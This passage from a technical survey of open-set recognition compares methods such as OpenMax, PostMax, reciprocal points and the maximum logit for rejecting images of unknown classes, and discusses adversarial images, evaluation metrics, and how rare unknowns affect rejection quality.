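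OpenMax can also reject images of known classes. One training photo labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contained a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama" for the whole photo, but accepted each object when Bendale and Boult cropped the image around it. OpenMax also represents each class by a single mean activation vector, which may describe a varied class poorly. For example, a baseball on a desk may activate different related classes from one that a pitcher is throwing, because the surroundings differ. Bendale and Boult suggested using several means per class.

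The designer must also choose the number of distances, the number of classes to revise and the probability threshold. Bendale and Boult recommend trying different combinations on known images plus a sample of unknown ones. They describe this as basic calibration, since nobody can optimize the settings for every input that might appear. Settings that suit the sample may not suit other unknowns.

The best settings vary widely. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) tuned OpenMax separately for three tests built from ImageNet. For networks with ordinary training, the best number of distances was 750 in two tests and 100 in the third, and the best number of classes to revise was five in two tests and two in the third.

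### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a photo altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network choose the wrong class. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, a network classified an altered image of a hammerhead as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected that answer, and after the image was slightly blurred, OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. Bendale and Boult argued that OpenMax makes such attacks harder because an attacker has to raise the target class's score while keeping the scores of the 999 other classes in a plausible pattern.

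Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested this argument with an attack that targets a whole activation vector. The attack changes an image's pixels slightly to bring its activations closer to a target vector, and repeats this until the network gives the desired answer or 500 steps have passed. They started from eight ordinary photos, two fooling images and two images of random noise, and tried to make the network assign each one to every other class.

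They first aimed at an artificial vector with 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others. This succeeded against softmax in at least 99% of attempts for every starting image, and against OpenMax in 64.5% to 91.0% of attempts, depending on the image.

The researchers then targeted the mean activation vector of the desired class, which OpenMax uses for comparison. The success rate against OpenMax rose to between 94.7% and 100%, about the same as for softmax under that attack. The altered photos were still almost identical to the originals by the researchers' measure of visual similarity. An attacker who knew the class means and could calculate how each pixel affected the activations could therefore match all 1,000 activations with little difficulty.

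### Methods that change the fit

The Extreme Value Machine, which Rudd, Jain and colleagues published in 2017, fits its curves to the gaps between classes instead of the outer edge of each class. For each training example, it finds the nearest examples from other classes and fits a Weibull curve to half of each distance. The curve gives a probability that falls with distance from the example, and falls sooner where another class is close. The model labels an input unknown if its probability is low for every example.

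*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) removes OpenMax's class means and distances. For each correctly classified image, it keeps the activations of every class except the winning one. It pools these activations across all the images of a class and fits a Weibull curve to the highest of them. With ten known classes, each image provides nine numbers instead of OpenMax's single distance, so there is more data for the fit. When classifying a new image, MetaMax revises only the activations of the classes below the top one.

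Lyu and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MetaMax scored 0.997 on handwritten digits, 0.977 on photographed house numbers, 0.938 on the small photos of CIFAR-10 and 0.846 on TinyImageNet. OpenGAN, which learns from additional examples, scored higher on all four. MetaMax also had consistently higher F-measures than OpenMax on two other networks. MetaMax's published algorithm repeats the exponential term from OpenMax's printed formula, so it is no help in deciding which version is right.

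PostMax instead divides a network's top activation by the length of its feature vector, which holds the features computed just before the activations. Long vectors can produce high activations, and in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that unknown images tended to have longer vectors than known ones in large networks trained on ImageNet. For one class in their example, the average length was 3.48 for known images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for unknowns that the network had mistaken for that class. PostMax converts the ratio to a probability with a generalized Pareto distribution, fitted to the same ratio for all correctly classified training images.

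PostMax also applies extreme value theory loosely, because the theorem concerns values above a high threshold and PostMax includes low ratios too. The curve is the same for every class and never falls as the ratio rises, so it cannot reverse the order of two inputs, and any improvement in AUROC must come from the division.

Cruz and colleagues tested PostMax on two modern networks and seven collections of unknown images, and it had the best AUROC in every case. With the Hiera network, its AUROC on the varied OpenImage-O collection was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for softmax. PostMax also had the highest accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance, where accuracy counts both correctly named known images and rejected unknown ones.

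PostMax lost that lead when the researchers chose the threshold using easy unknowns and then tested on hard ones that closely resembled known classes. With Hiera, its accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 67.3% for softmax. PostMax still separated known from unknown images better on the same test images, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.73, but the threshold was wrong for the harder unknowns.

### OpenMax in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

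Researchers still use OpenMax as a baseline. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) includes OpenMax and PostMax among its baselines, and *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (2026) describes OpenMax as a common reference baseline. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) instead lists it among earlier methods and names softmax confidence and its variants as the common baselines. Cruz and colleagues left OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine out of their tests because they considered both "much worse" than newer methods.

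Van den Bergh and colleagues' comparison includes OpenMax, the maximum-logit baseline, which uses the top activation as the score, and GHOST (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025). Like OpenMax, GHOST compares inputs with class means. It records the mean and spread of every feature for each class, then divides the top activation by the input's total deviation from the class's usual values.

The table gives AUROC for networks with ordinary training. The CIFAR tests use four known classes and either 10 or 50 unknown ones. P1, P2 and P3 are the three ImageNet tests, ordered by increasing similarity between known and unknown classes.

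| Test | Softmax | OpenMax | Maximum logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.918 |
| ImageNet P1 | 0.953 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet P2 | 0.801 | 0.834 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.889 |
| ImageNet P3 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.886 |

OpenMax did well on P1, where unknowns were least like the known classes, but did no better than softmax on P3, where unknowns were most like them. This fits the weakness Bendale and Boult had reported. The maximum logit, which needs no curve or class means, beat OpenMax on four of the five tests. PostMax beat the maximum logit on P2 and P3 but trailed it on both CIFAR tests. Cruz and colleagues had noted that the difference in vector length reverses on small data sets, where unknowns have the shorter vectors.

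*GHOST*'s results on P1 and P2 suggest that PostMax has since lost its lead on large image sets too. *COSTARR* (2025) introduced another method that outperformed PostMax.

The OpenMax in this table differs slightly from the 2015 method. Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which measures only the angle between two vectors. They warned that cosine distance alone does not limit open space, because an input can point in the same direction as a class mean and still lie far from it. Van den Bergh and colleagues and *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) both used a later implementation from the original research group that relies on scaled cosine distance alone. That version ignores vector length, which PostMax, GHOST and the maximum logit all use.

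## Training classifiers to separate known from unknown classes

OpenMax and PostMax start from a trained network, so they can use only the differences between known and unknown inputs that ordinary training produces. Other methods change the training to make those differences larger. Since examples of unknown unknowns are unavailable, these methods train instead on known unknowns, artificial images, or learned points in the feature space that represent "not this class".

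### Training with known unknowns

Designers who have images from outside the known classes usually treat them as one more class. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) object in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that this forces the network to put all unknown inputs in one region of the feature space, however different they look.

Their alternative has no extra class. It trains the network to give each image in the folder equal probabilities for all the known classes. They call the training objective the entropic open-set loss:

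J(x) = −log S_c(x), if x belongs to known class c

J(x) = −(1/C) × Σ log S_k(x), if x is a known unknown

S_k(x) is the softmax output for class k, and the sum runs over all C known classes. For images of known classes, the loss is the ordinary training loss. For a known unknown, the loss is lowest when every output equals 1/C. With dogs, birds and frogs as the known classes, that minimum is about 1.10. If the network gave a cat from the folder the same outputs as the raccoon in the first section (97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%), the loss would be about 3.02, and training would move the outputs toward 1/3 each, so that a softmax threshold could reject the cat.

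A second version, the objectosphere loss, adds a penalty based on the length of the feature vector F(x):

λ × max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)², if x belongs to a known class

λ × ‖F(x)‖², if x is a known unknown

Here ξ is the minimum length for known classes and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If ξ is 50, a dog with a feature vector of length 30 adds 400λ to the loss, a dog with length 60 adds nothing, and a cat with length 30 adds 900λ. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that unknown inputs often have shorter feature vectors, and the penalty exaggerates this difference. They proved that if the network's final layer has no constant terms, the loss for a known unknown is lowest only when its feature vector is zero. The proof covers only the known unknowns used in training.

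The table shows the percentage of known images that each method classified correctly at the threshold where it accepted 1% of the unknown unknowns. In the first test, the known classes were handwritten digits and the known unknowns were letters. In the other two tests, the known classes were the ten in CIFAR-10 and the known unknowns came from half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100. The scaled version multiplies the softmax output by the length of the feature vector.

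| Unknown unknowns | Softmax | "Other" class | Entropic | Objectosphere | Scaled objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 | not reported |
| Remaining CIFAR-100 categories | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 43.3 |
| Photographed house numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

The gains were large for characters and modest for photographs. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary softmax training.

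The choice of known unknowns also mattered. When the known classes were digits, training with letters helped the network reject CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not help it reject letters. Letters look like digits, so training with them teaches the network where the digit classes should end. The method therefore works best if future unknowns resemble the known unknowns or are even less like the known classes. For a dog classifier that may encounter raccoons, training with cat pictures is probably more useful than training with car pictures. Outlier exposure, a related method that trains on a large auxiliary collection of images, does best on the standard small benchmarks but performs poorly on large-scale ones.

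### Generated unknowns

A designer with no suitable known unknowns can try to generate them. Neal and colleagues proposed one such method, OSRCI, in 2018. It makes "counterfactual" images, which are similar to a training image but should not belong to its class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the procedure:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the K known classes.
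2. Train an encoder E, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a generator G, which turns such a vector back into an image. The generator's loss falls when the rebuilt image is close to the original and when another network, the discriminator, rates it as realistic.
3. For a training image x, search for the vector z that minimizes ‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ e^(s_i(G(z)))), where s_i is the classifier's score for class i.
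4. Label the resulting images "unknown" and train a new classifier with K + 1 classes.

In step 3, the first term keeps the new image similar to x, and the second term is small only when the new image has low scores for every known class. For a dog image with scores of 6, 2 and 1, the second term is about 6.03. If changing the image lowers the scores to −2, −2 and −3, the term falls to about 0.28.

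The method assumes that unknown classes lie just outside the known ones, and that a generator trained only on known classes can produce images resembling the unknown ones. It also relies on the first classifier to determine when an image is no longer a dog. If that classifier gives raccoons high scores for "dog", the search will avoid raccoon-like images, which the new classifier needs most. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) objects more broadly that generative methods have no true representation of what unknowns look like.

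### Points that stand for "not this class"

Reciprocal-point methods do not need any unknown images. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) introduced them, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, developed the version that later researchers usually compare with. Each known class k has a learned reciprocal point P_k, which represents everything outside the class. The distance from an input to this point is

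d(x, P_k) = ‖F(x) − P_k‖² ÷ m − F(x) · P_k

where m is the number of features. The last term increases the distance when the two vectors point in opposite directions. If there are two features and the "non-dog" point is at (−1, 0), a dog at (3, 0) has a distance of 16/2 + 3 = 11. An input at (0, 0) has a distance of only 0.5.

The probability of class k is e^(γd(x, P_k)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the classes, where γ sets how sharply probability rises with distance. An input is thus most likely to be a dog if "non-dog" is the reciprocal point farthest from it. For a training image of class k, the loss is

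L = −log p(k | x) + λ × max(‖F(x) − P_k‖² ÷ m − R, 0)

The first term moves dogs away from the "non-dog" point, and the second stops them from moving much beyond a learned limit R. The known classes therefore end up around the edge of a bounded region, with the reciprocal points nearer the middle. To judge whether an input is familiar, the method measures the input's largest distance from any reciprocal point.

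The method works if unknown inputs fall near the middle of the feature space. Chen and colleagues expect most of them to fall there, because a network trained on a limited set of classes has few features that an unknown image would activate strongly. An image of a wolf could still activate the features for dogs and end up among the dog images. Chen and colleagues' theorem about the limit R covers examples of the other known classes but not unknown classes.

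They also trained the classifier on generated images. Their generator maximizes the sum of two terms, which measure how realistic the discriminator rates an image and how close to equal the image's distances to the reciprocal points are. The classifier is then trained to keep those distances nearly equal. This raised AUROC on TinyImageNet, the hardest of their benchmarks, from 0.762 to 0.782. The generated images needed their own normalization layers, because training on digits collapsed when they shared these layers with real images.

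### A well-trained ordinary classifier

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that much of the large lead these methods seemed to have over softmax came from a weak baseline. Most papers quoted softmax results from Neal and colleagues' work, whose public code trained each network for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training for 100 epochs raised softmax's AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.577 to 0.689.

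Vaze and colleagues then trained for 600 epochs with more varied image distortions and other standard improvements. They also replaced the highest softmax probability with the maximum logit, the highest class score before softmax. In the first section's example, softmax gives the dog and the raccoon the same 97.6%, but their maximum logits are 6 and 2. These changes raised the ordinary classifier's AUROC on TinyImageNet to 0.830.

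The table gives AUROC on the six standard benchmarks. OpenHybrid, another leading method at the time, estimates how common an input's features are in the training data.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, as previously reported | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| OSRCI | 0.988 | 0.910 | 0.699 | 0.838 | 0.827 | 0.586 |
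| OpenHybrid | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| Reciprocal points with generated images | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| The same, with improved training | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.825 |
| Maximum logit, with improved training | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |

The maximum logit beat all previously published results on four of the six benchmarks, the exceptions being MNIST and CIFAR-10. The specialized training used by reciprocal points added almost nothing once both methods had the same training improvements. Each method was ahead on three benchmarks, and their averages differed by only 0.0003. The two also performed similarly on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a harder set of tests that Vaze and colleagues built.

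Across methods and standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unknowns. Part of this correlation must come from differences between the data sets, since both scores are higher on digits than on TinyImageNet. Comparisons within a single data set are better evidence, and on TinyImageNet the correlation across different ways of training the same network was 0.93.

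Vaze and colleagues compared several types of network on ImageNet, using 1,000 known classes and two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.88 for the hard set, whose classes were similar to the known ones, and 0.63 for the easy set, whose classes were less similar. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC on the hard set but only about 40% on the easy set. Among ResNets alone, the correlation was at least 0.99 on both sets.

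However, factors other than accuracy also matter. On TinyImageNet, adding label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class below 100%, raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and AUROC by 0.046. An earlier change to the image distortions had raised accuracy by 2.1 points but AUROC by only 0.018. Rabinowitz and colleagues also found that the averages can hide large differences between classes. Specialized scores can still help on large data sets, as their GHOST method did in the previous section's ImageNet comparison.

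### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, it is right in a fraction p of the cases where its confidence is p. Minimizing the usual training loss on infinite data would produce such a classifier. They suppose that a classifier with a lower test error is closer to this ideal, and so better at giving low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If low confidence also indicates an unknown class, a more accurate classifier should detect unknowns better.

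The argument that an accurate classifier is well calibrated, and can therefore detect unknown classes by its low confidence, is weakest at the last step, because calibration concerns only inputs from known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on dogs, birds and frogs and still label every raccoon "dog" with 99% confidence. The step from accuracy to calibration is also an assumption, since a classifier can be right most of the time and still be overconfident when it is wrong.

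The argument is also about probabilities, but the best results came from the maximum logit. Good calibration does not guarantee that the maximum logit is useful, because inputs with identical probabilities can have different maximum logits.

Vaze and colleagues explain more directly why the maximum logit works. When a network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening the image's feature vector usually lowers the loss. When the classification is uncertain, a long vector can increase the loss if the prediction is wrong, so training tends to keep the vector short. If the network responds to unknown images as it does to difficult known ones, their vectors will also be short and their logits low. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Vaze and colleagues found that vectors for known classes grew much more during training than those for unknown classes. Cruz and colleagues, however, found the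 opposite in large ImageNet networks.

### Missing familiar features

According to the familiarity hypothesis, a low maximum logit mainly indicates that familiar features are missing, not that the network has detected anything new. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) credit the hypothesis to Dietterich and Guyer in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. For example, a dog classifier has features for a dog's ears, muzzle and coat. A raccoon may get a low score because it activates few of these features, even if the network has no feature for the raccoon's mask or ringed tail.

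In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activate about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes strongly activate about six. Blurring an object in an image shows which features depend on the object rather than the background. One test examined the photograph of an unknown class that had the lowest maximum logit. Weak activation of features that normally support the chosen class accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall in its score, and all other features together accounted for 1.3 points.

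If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects while leaving the unknown ones sharp reduced AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. The hypothesis also implies that learning more features should improve detection. In a test with ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, training on the other 80 classes as well raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the familiarity score did not use the outputs for those 80.

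The hypothesis predicts a serious failure when an unknown object appears with familiar features. In a photo of a raccoon beside a dog, the dog activates all the usual features, so the maximum logit stays high and the system accepts the photo as a known class. Finding the objects first and scoring each one separately would help here, but not with a wolf, which itself has many of a dog's features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident mistakes on unknown classes that closely resemble known ones.

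An attacker can also add familiar features deliberately. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested this on a TinyImageNet classifier with 20 known classes, whose maximum logit separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of 0.83. Their simplest attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the maximum logit, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. A stronger attack repeats the process and adjusts the size of each pixel's change.

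When they applied the simple attack to every image, known and unknown images both looked more familiar, so their ranking changed little. When they altered only the unknown images, AUROC fell to 0.12 with the simple attack and 0.01 with the stronger one. At 0.01, an unknown image looks more familiar than a known one 99% of the time. These figures are more relevant because someone trying to get an unknown image accepted would alter only that image.

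Making known images look unknown was harder but also possible, and it lowered AUROC to 0.34 and 0.06. These results come from one small network and one data set, and Enevoldsen and colleagues did not test others.

### Pretrained encoders and lists of names

Large pretrained networks have features for many more things, which should help if the familiarity hypothesis is right. However, it is harder to tell which classes are unknown to them. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a vision transformer did not follow the trend between accuracy and AUROC, but its pretraining had included classes that the test treated as unknown.

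In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on top of BioCLIP-2, a pretrained encoder that they left unchanged. One version covered African animals and the other Swedish animals, and the unknowns included zebras, giraffes and baboons. The table gives AUROC for five of the methods they tested. NNGuide adjusts the classifier's confidence by how close the input is to known examples, and their own method, NCMAgreement, checks whether the classifier's probabilities agree with the input's distances from the class means.

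| Method | African animals | Swedish animals |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.931 | 0.912 |
| OpenMax | 0.925 | 0.916 |
| PostMax | 0.942 | 0.806 |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 0.978 |
| NCMAgreement | 0.934 | 0.954 |

PostMax gave the best result on African animals, with plain softmax within about 0.01 of it, but PostMax was far worse than softmax on Swedish animals. A designer therefore could not have relied on the results for one group of animals to choose a method for the other. Some of the images came from TreeOfLife, a collection used to train BioCLIP encoders, so many of the "unknown" species were probably new only to the small classifier. Results could be worse for species that the encoder was not trained on.

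Vision-language models can recognize classes that nobody listed during training, so Luo and colleagues define what is unknown separately for each model. In their definition, a model recognizes a concept in an image if the similarity between the image and the concept's text exceeds a threshold chosen for that model. Broad training still leaves gaps, and *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments* (2026) reports one for unusual marine and coastal classes. *The Finer the Better* (2025) notes that models using handwritten or rigidly learned prompts struggle to reject unknowns that closely resemble known classes.

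A model that recognizes raccoons still cannot answer "raccoon" if the user's list contains only dogs, birds and frogs. Miller and colleagues, whose tests on such lists are described in the first section, also compared ways of scoring confidence. For the CLIP model, softmax over the listed names had an AUROC of 0.797, while the raw similarity to the best-matching name had 0.722. This reverses the usual result, in which the maximum logit does better than softmax. One likely reason is that the similarity measure compares only the directions of vectors, not their lengths.

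Another experiment added meaningless names such as "braxl" to the list of class names, so that unknown images could match one of those instead of a real name. With 2,500 such names, the ImageBind model gave a real but wrong name to 22,872 of the 50,000 images whose correct name was missing, down from all 50,000. But its accuracy when the correct name was present fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some of those images also matched a meaningless name best. In some models, the added names caught only low-confidence mistakes, which a confidence threshold could have removed anyway.

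More accurate vision-language classifiers were generally better at separating known from unknown classes, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers. Miller and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and this ability among seven models that locate objects as well as name them. One of these, ViLD, detected listed objects most accurately but was the worst at separating correct detections from mistakes on unlisted objects.

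## Measuring rejection and the limits of what it can detect

To test an open-set classifier, researchers train it on some classes of a labelled data set and withhold the others to serve as unknowns. With CIFAR-10, they usually train on six classes and add images from the other four at test time, then repeat this with five different divisions of the classes and average the results. The test measures how often the classifier fails to reject images from classes the evaluator chose to withhold, and the rate may be quite different for the unknowns it encounters in use.

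### Openness and similarity

Researchers often describe such a test by its openness, using the formula from Scheirer and colleagues' 2013 paper. The TinyImageNet test has 20 training classes, the same 20 classes as targets, and 200 classes in testing:

openness = 1 − √(2 × 20 ÷ (200 + 20)) ≈ 57%

*Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) gives an openness of about 13% for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, 33% for CIFAR+10 and 63% for CIFAR+50. These figures are a poor guide to difficulty. The well-trained maximum-logit classifier from the previous section did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although the two are equally open. It also did much better on CIFAR+50, the most open of these tests, than on TinyImageNet.

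Vaze and colleagues compared how the number of unknown classes and their similarity to the known classes affect AUROC on ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points. Replacing dissimilar unknown classes with the same number of similar ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, although openness did not change. The number of classes matters so little partly because AUROC is an average over pairs of known and unknown images, and drawing more classes from the same pool barely changes that average.

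The Semantic Shift Benchmark, by Vaze and colleagues, sorts unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. For ImageNet, it uses the data set's tree of categories, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal". Vaze and colleagues added up the steps through the tree from each candidate class to each of the 1,000 known classes, then used the totals to pick 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard unknown classes.

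The benchmark also covers birds, cars and aircraft. Each bird photo has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and averaging these labels gives a profile for each species. A withheld species counts as hard if its profile closely matches that of a known species. All the images in the bird test show birds, so a classifier has to detect that the species is new. In the older CIFAR+10 test, a network trained on planes, cars, ships and trucks has to reject bees and porcupines, which it could do from colours or backgrounds.

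The maximum logit's AUROC fell from 0.883 on easy birds to 0.793 on harder ones, and from 0.907 to 0.823 on aircraft. Researchers would normally pretrain these networks on ImageNet, but Vaze and colleagues did not, because ImageNet contains some of the classes that were supposed to be unknown.

### A trained class among the unknowns

A test is invalid if one of its "unknown" classes was in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports such a case from an audit of a detector on scanned documents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, so in about two thirds of pairs it scored the "unknown" document as more familiar than the known one.

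The supposedly unknown class, memos, was in the data used to train the network and to fit the detector, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detector, and AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911. The AUROC of two simpler detectors, based on distances between documents' features, rose from 0.555 to 0.937 and from 0.634 to 0.924.

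The error was in the class split being audited. The original work on the underlying method used a different class, advertisements, and correctly kept it out of training. Balachandran then developed a check for this error, which looks for a class that a supervised classifier can separate almost perfectly but ordinary detectors can barely separate. In a controlled trial, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean ones. Among 24 standard pairs of data sets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair. This kind of contamination therefore seems uncommon in standard tests that take their unknowns from a separate data set.

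Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, which found that more than half the images in some widely used collections of "unknown" images contained objects from known classes. A detector that accepts one of these images is marked wrong, even though accepting it is reasonable.

### Ranking and thresholds

AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, without using a threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. Suppose detector A scores 10% of unknown inputs as more familiar than every known input, and the other 90% as less familiar than every known input. Detector B scores 10% of known inputs as less familiar than every unknown input, and the other 90% as more familiar than every unknown input. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. With thresholds that accept 95% of known inputs, A accepts 10% of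 the unknowns and B accepts all of them.

Many papers report the share of unknown inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. Researchers in face recognition and related fields use two error rates at a fixed threshold. The first is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts, and the second is the share of known inputs that it either rejects or gives the wrong name. The second rate matters because a system can correctly recognize that a face belongs to someone on its list and still name the wrong person. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) applies both rates to text.

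The F-measure is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it and R is the share of the class's images that the classifier finds. *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021) calculates it for 15 known classes and for "unknown", then averages the 16 results. The F-measure depends on the threshold and the mix of test images. If a classifier finds 80 of 100 dogs and wrongly labels 20 unknown images "dog", its F-measure for dogs is 0.80. With five times as many unknown images, it might wrongly label 100 of them "dog", and its F-measure would fall to 0.57 even though the classifier had not changed.

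Even with a good ranking, the designer still has to choose a threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged but makes the old threshold useless. The designer can set the threshold using known images alone, for instance by accepting 95% of them. This fixes the rate of false rejections at about 5%, but not the rate of missed unknowns. The designer can estimate that rate from sample unknowns, but the estimate holds only if later unknowns are about as hard to detect. PostMax, for example, lost its lead in accuracy when its threshold was set using easy unknowns and it was tested on hard ones.

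### When unknowns are rare

Suppose a detector rejects 95% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones, and that one input in 1,000 is unknown. Out of a million inputs, it rejects 950 of the 1,000 unknown ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 known ones. Only about 1.9% of its 50,900 rejections are correct.

The share of correct rejections depends heavily on how common unknowns are, although the detector's two error rates and its AUROC stay the same:

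| Share of inputs that are unknown | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark uses 50,000 known test images and 50,000 images for each unknown set, so it corresponds to the first row. If only one input in 1,000 were unknown, the detector could reject at most about 0.1% of known inputs for half its rejections to be correct.

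A system that never rejected anything would make 1,000 errors in the million inputs, compared with 50,000 for this detector. The detector is still worth using if a missed unknown is more than about 53 times as harmful as a false rejection, since it catches 950 unknowns but falsely rejects 49,950 known inputs. It could also serve as a first filter for human reviewers, who would find one unknown in every 54 rejected inputs instead of one in every 1,000, though they would have to check nearly 51,000 inputs to find all 950.

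### Weighing errors when the share of unknowns is uncertain

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) puts such trade-offs into one formula:

loss = (1 − a − b) × P(accepted with the wrong label, if known) + a × P(rejected, if known) + b × P(accepted, if unknown)

The weights a and b must reflect how harmful each error is and how common unknowns are. If a missed unknown does 100 times as much harm as a false rejection, b should be about a tenth of a when one input in 1,000 is unknown, but about equal to a when one in 100 is. Tenfold uncertainty about the share of unknowns therefore means tenfold uncertainty about the right ratio of b to a. The paper also constructs a case in which the best rule rejects every input but a softmax threshold accepts them all, because the network assigns high confidence to each one.

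Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev rank decisions by the decision risk from their *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk* paper, described earlier, so that a person can review the riskiest first. They use labelled examples to tune the weight of each type of error. On a face-recognition benchmark, this raised the quality of the ordering from 0.44 to 0.83, where 0 is random and 1 puts every error first.

However, their model assumes throughout that half of all inputs are unknown. They report that earlier work found the model robust to this choice, and a wrong share affects an ordering less than it affects a probability. For example, if the model gives an input a 90% chance of being unknown under this assumption, the same evidence gives only a 0.9% chance when one input in 1,000 is unknown.

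The share of unknowns can sometimes be estimated from the training data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set can include only labels already seen, it misses the right label whenever that label is new. In one of the paper's examples, the next label has a 50% chance of being new, so the sets can contain the right label at most half the time. The paper's method adds a placeholder for "a label not seen before" and includes it unless a statistical test rules it out.

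Their test is closely related to the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species. Under this estimate, the chance that the next label is new is roughly the share of examples whose label has appeared only once. If 30 species each appear in only one of 1,000 wildlife photos, the estimated chance that the next photo shows a new species is 3%.

The guarantee requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Photos from one camera over one season might roughly satisfy this. A typical benchmark would not, because its designers chose the classes and collected hundreds of images of each. No label appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero however many unknown classes appeared in the new data.

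### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and thresholds cannot fix the underlying problem. Some detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, and others measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to give, but neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution. Training a network to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane, so it may confidently label an airplane "dog" because of a feature that happened to separate the two animals.

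A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped heavily with its features for cats. A detector using Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to a class mean while allowing for how much each feature varies, had an AUROC of 0.537.

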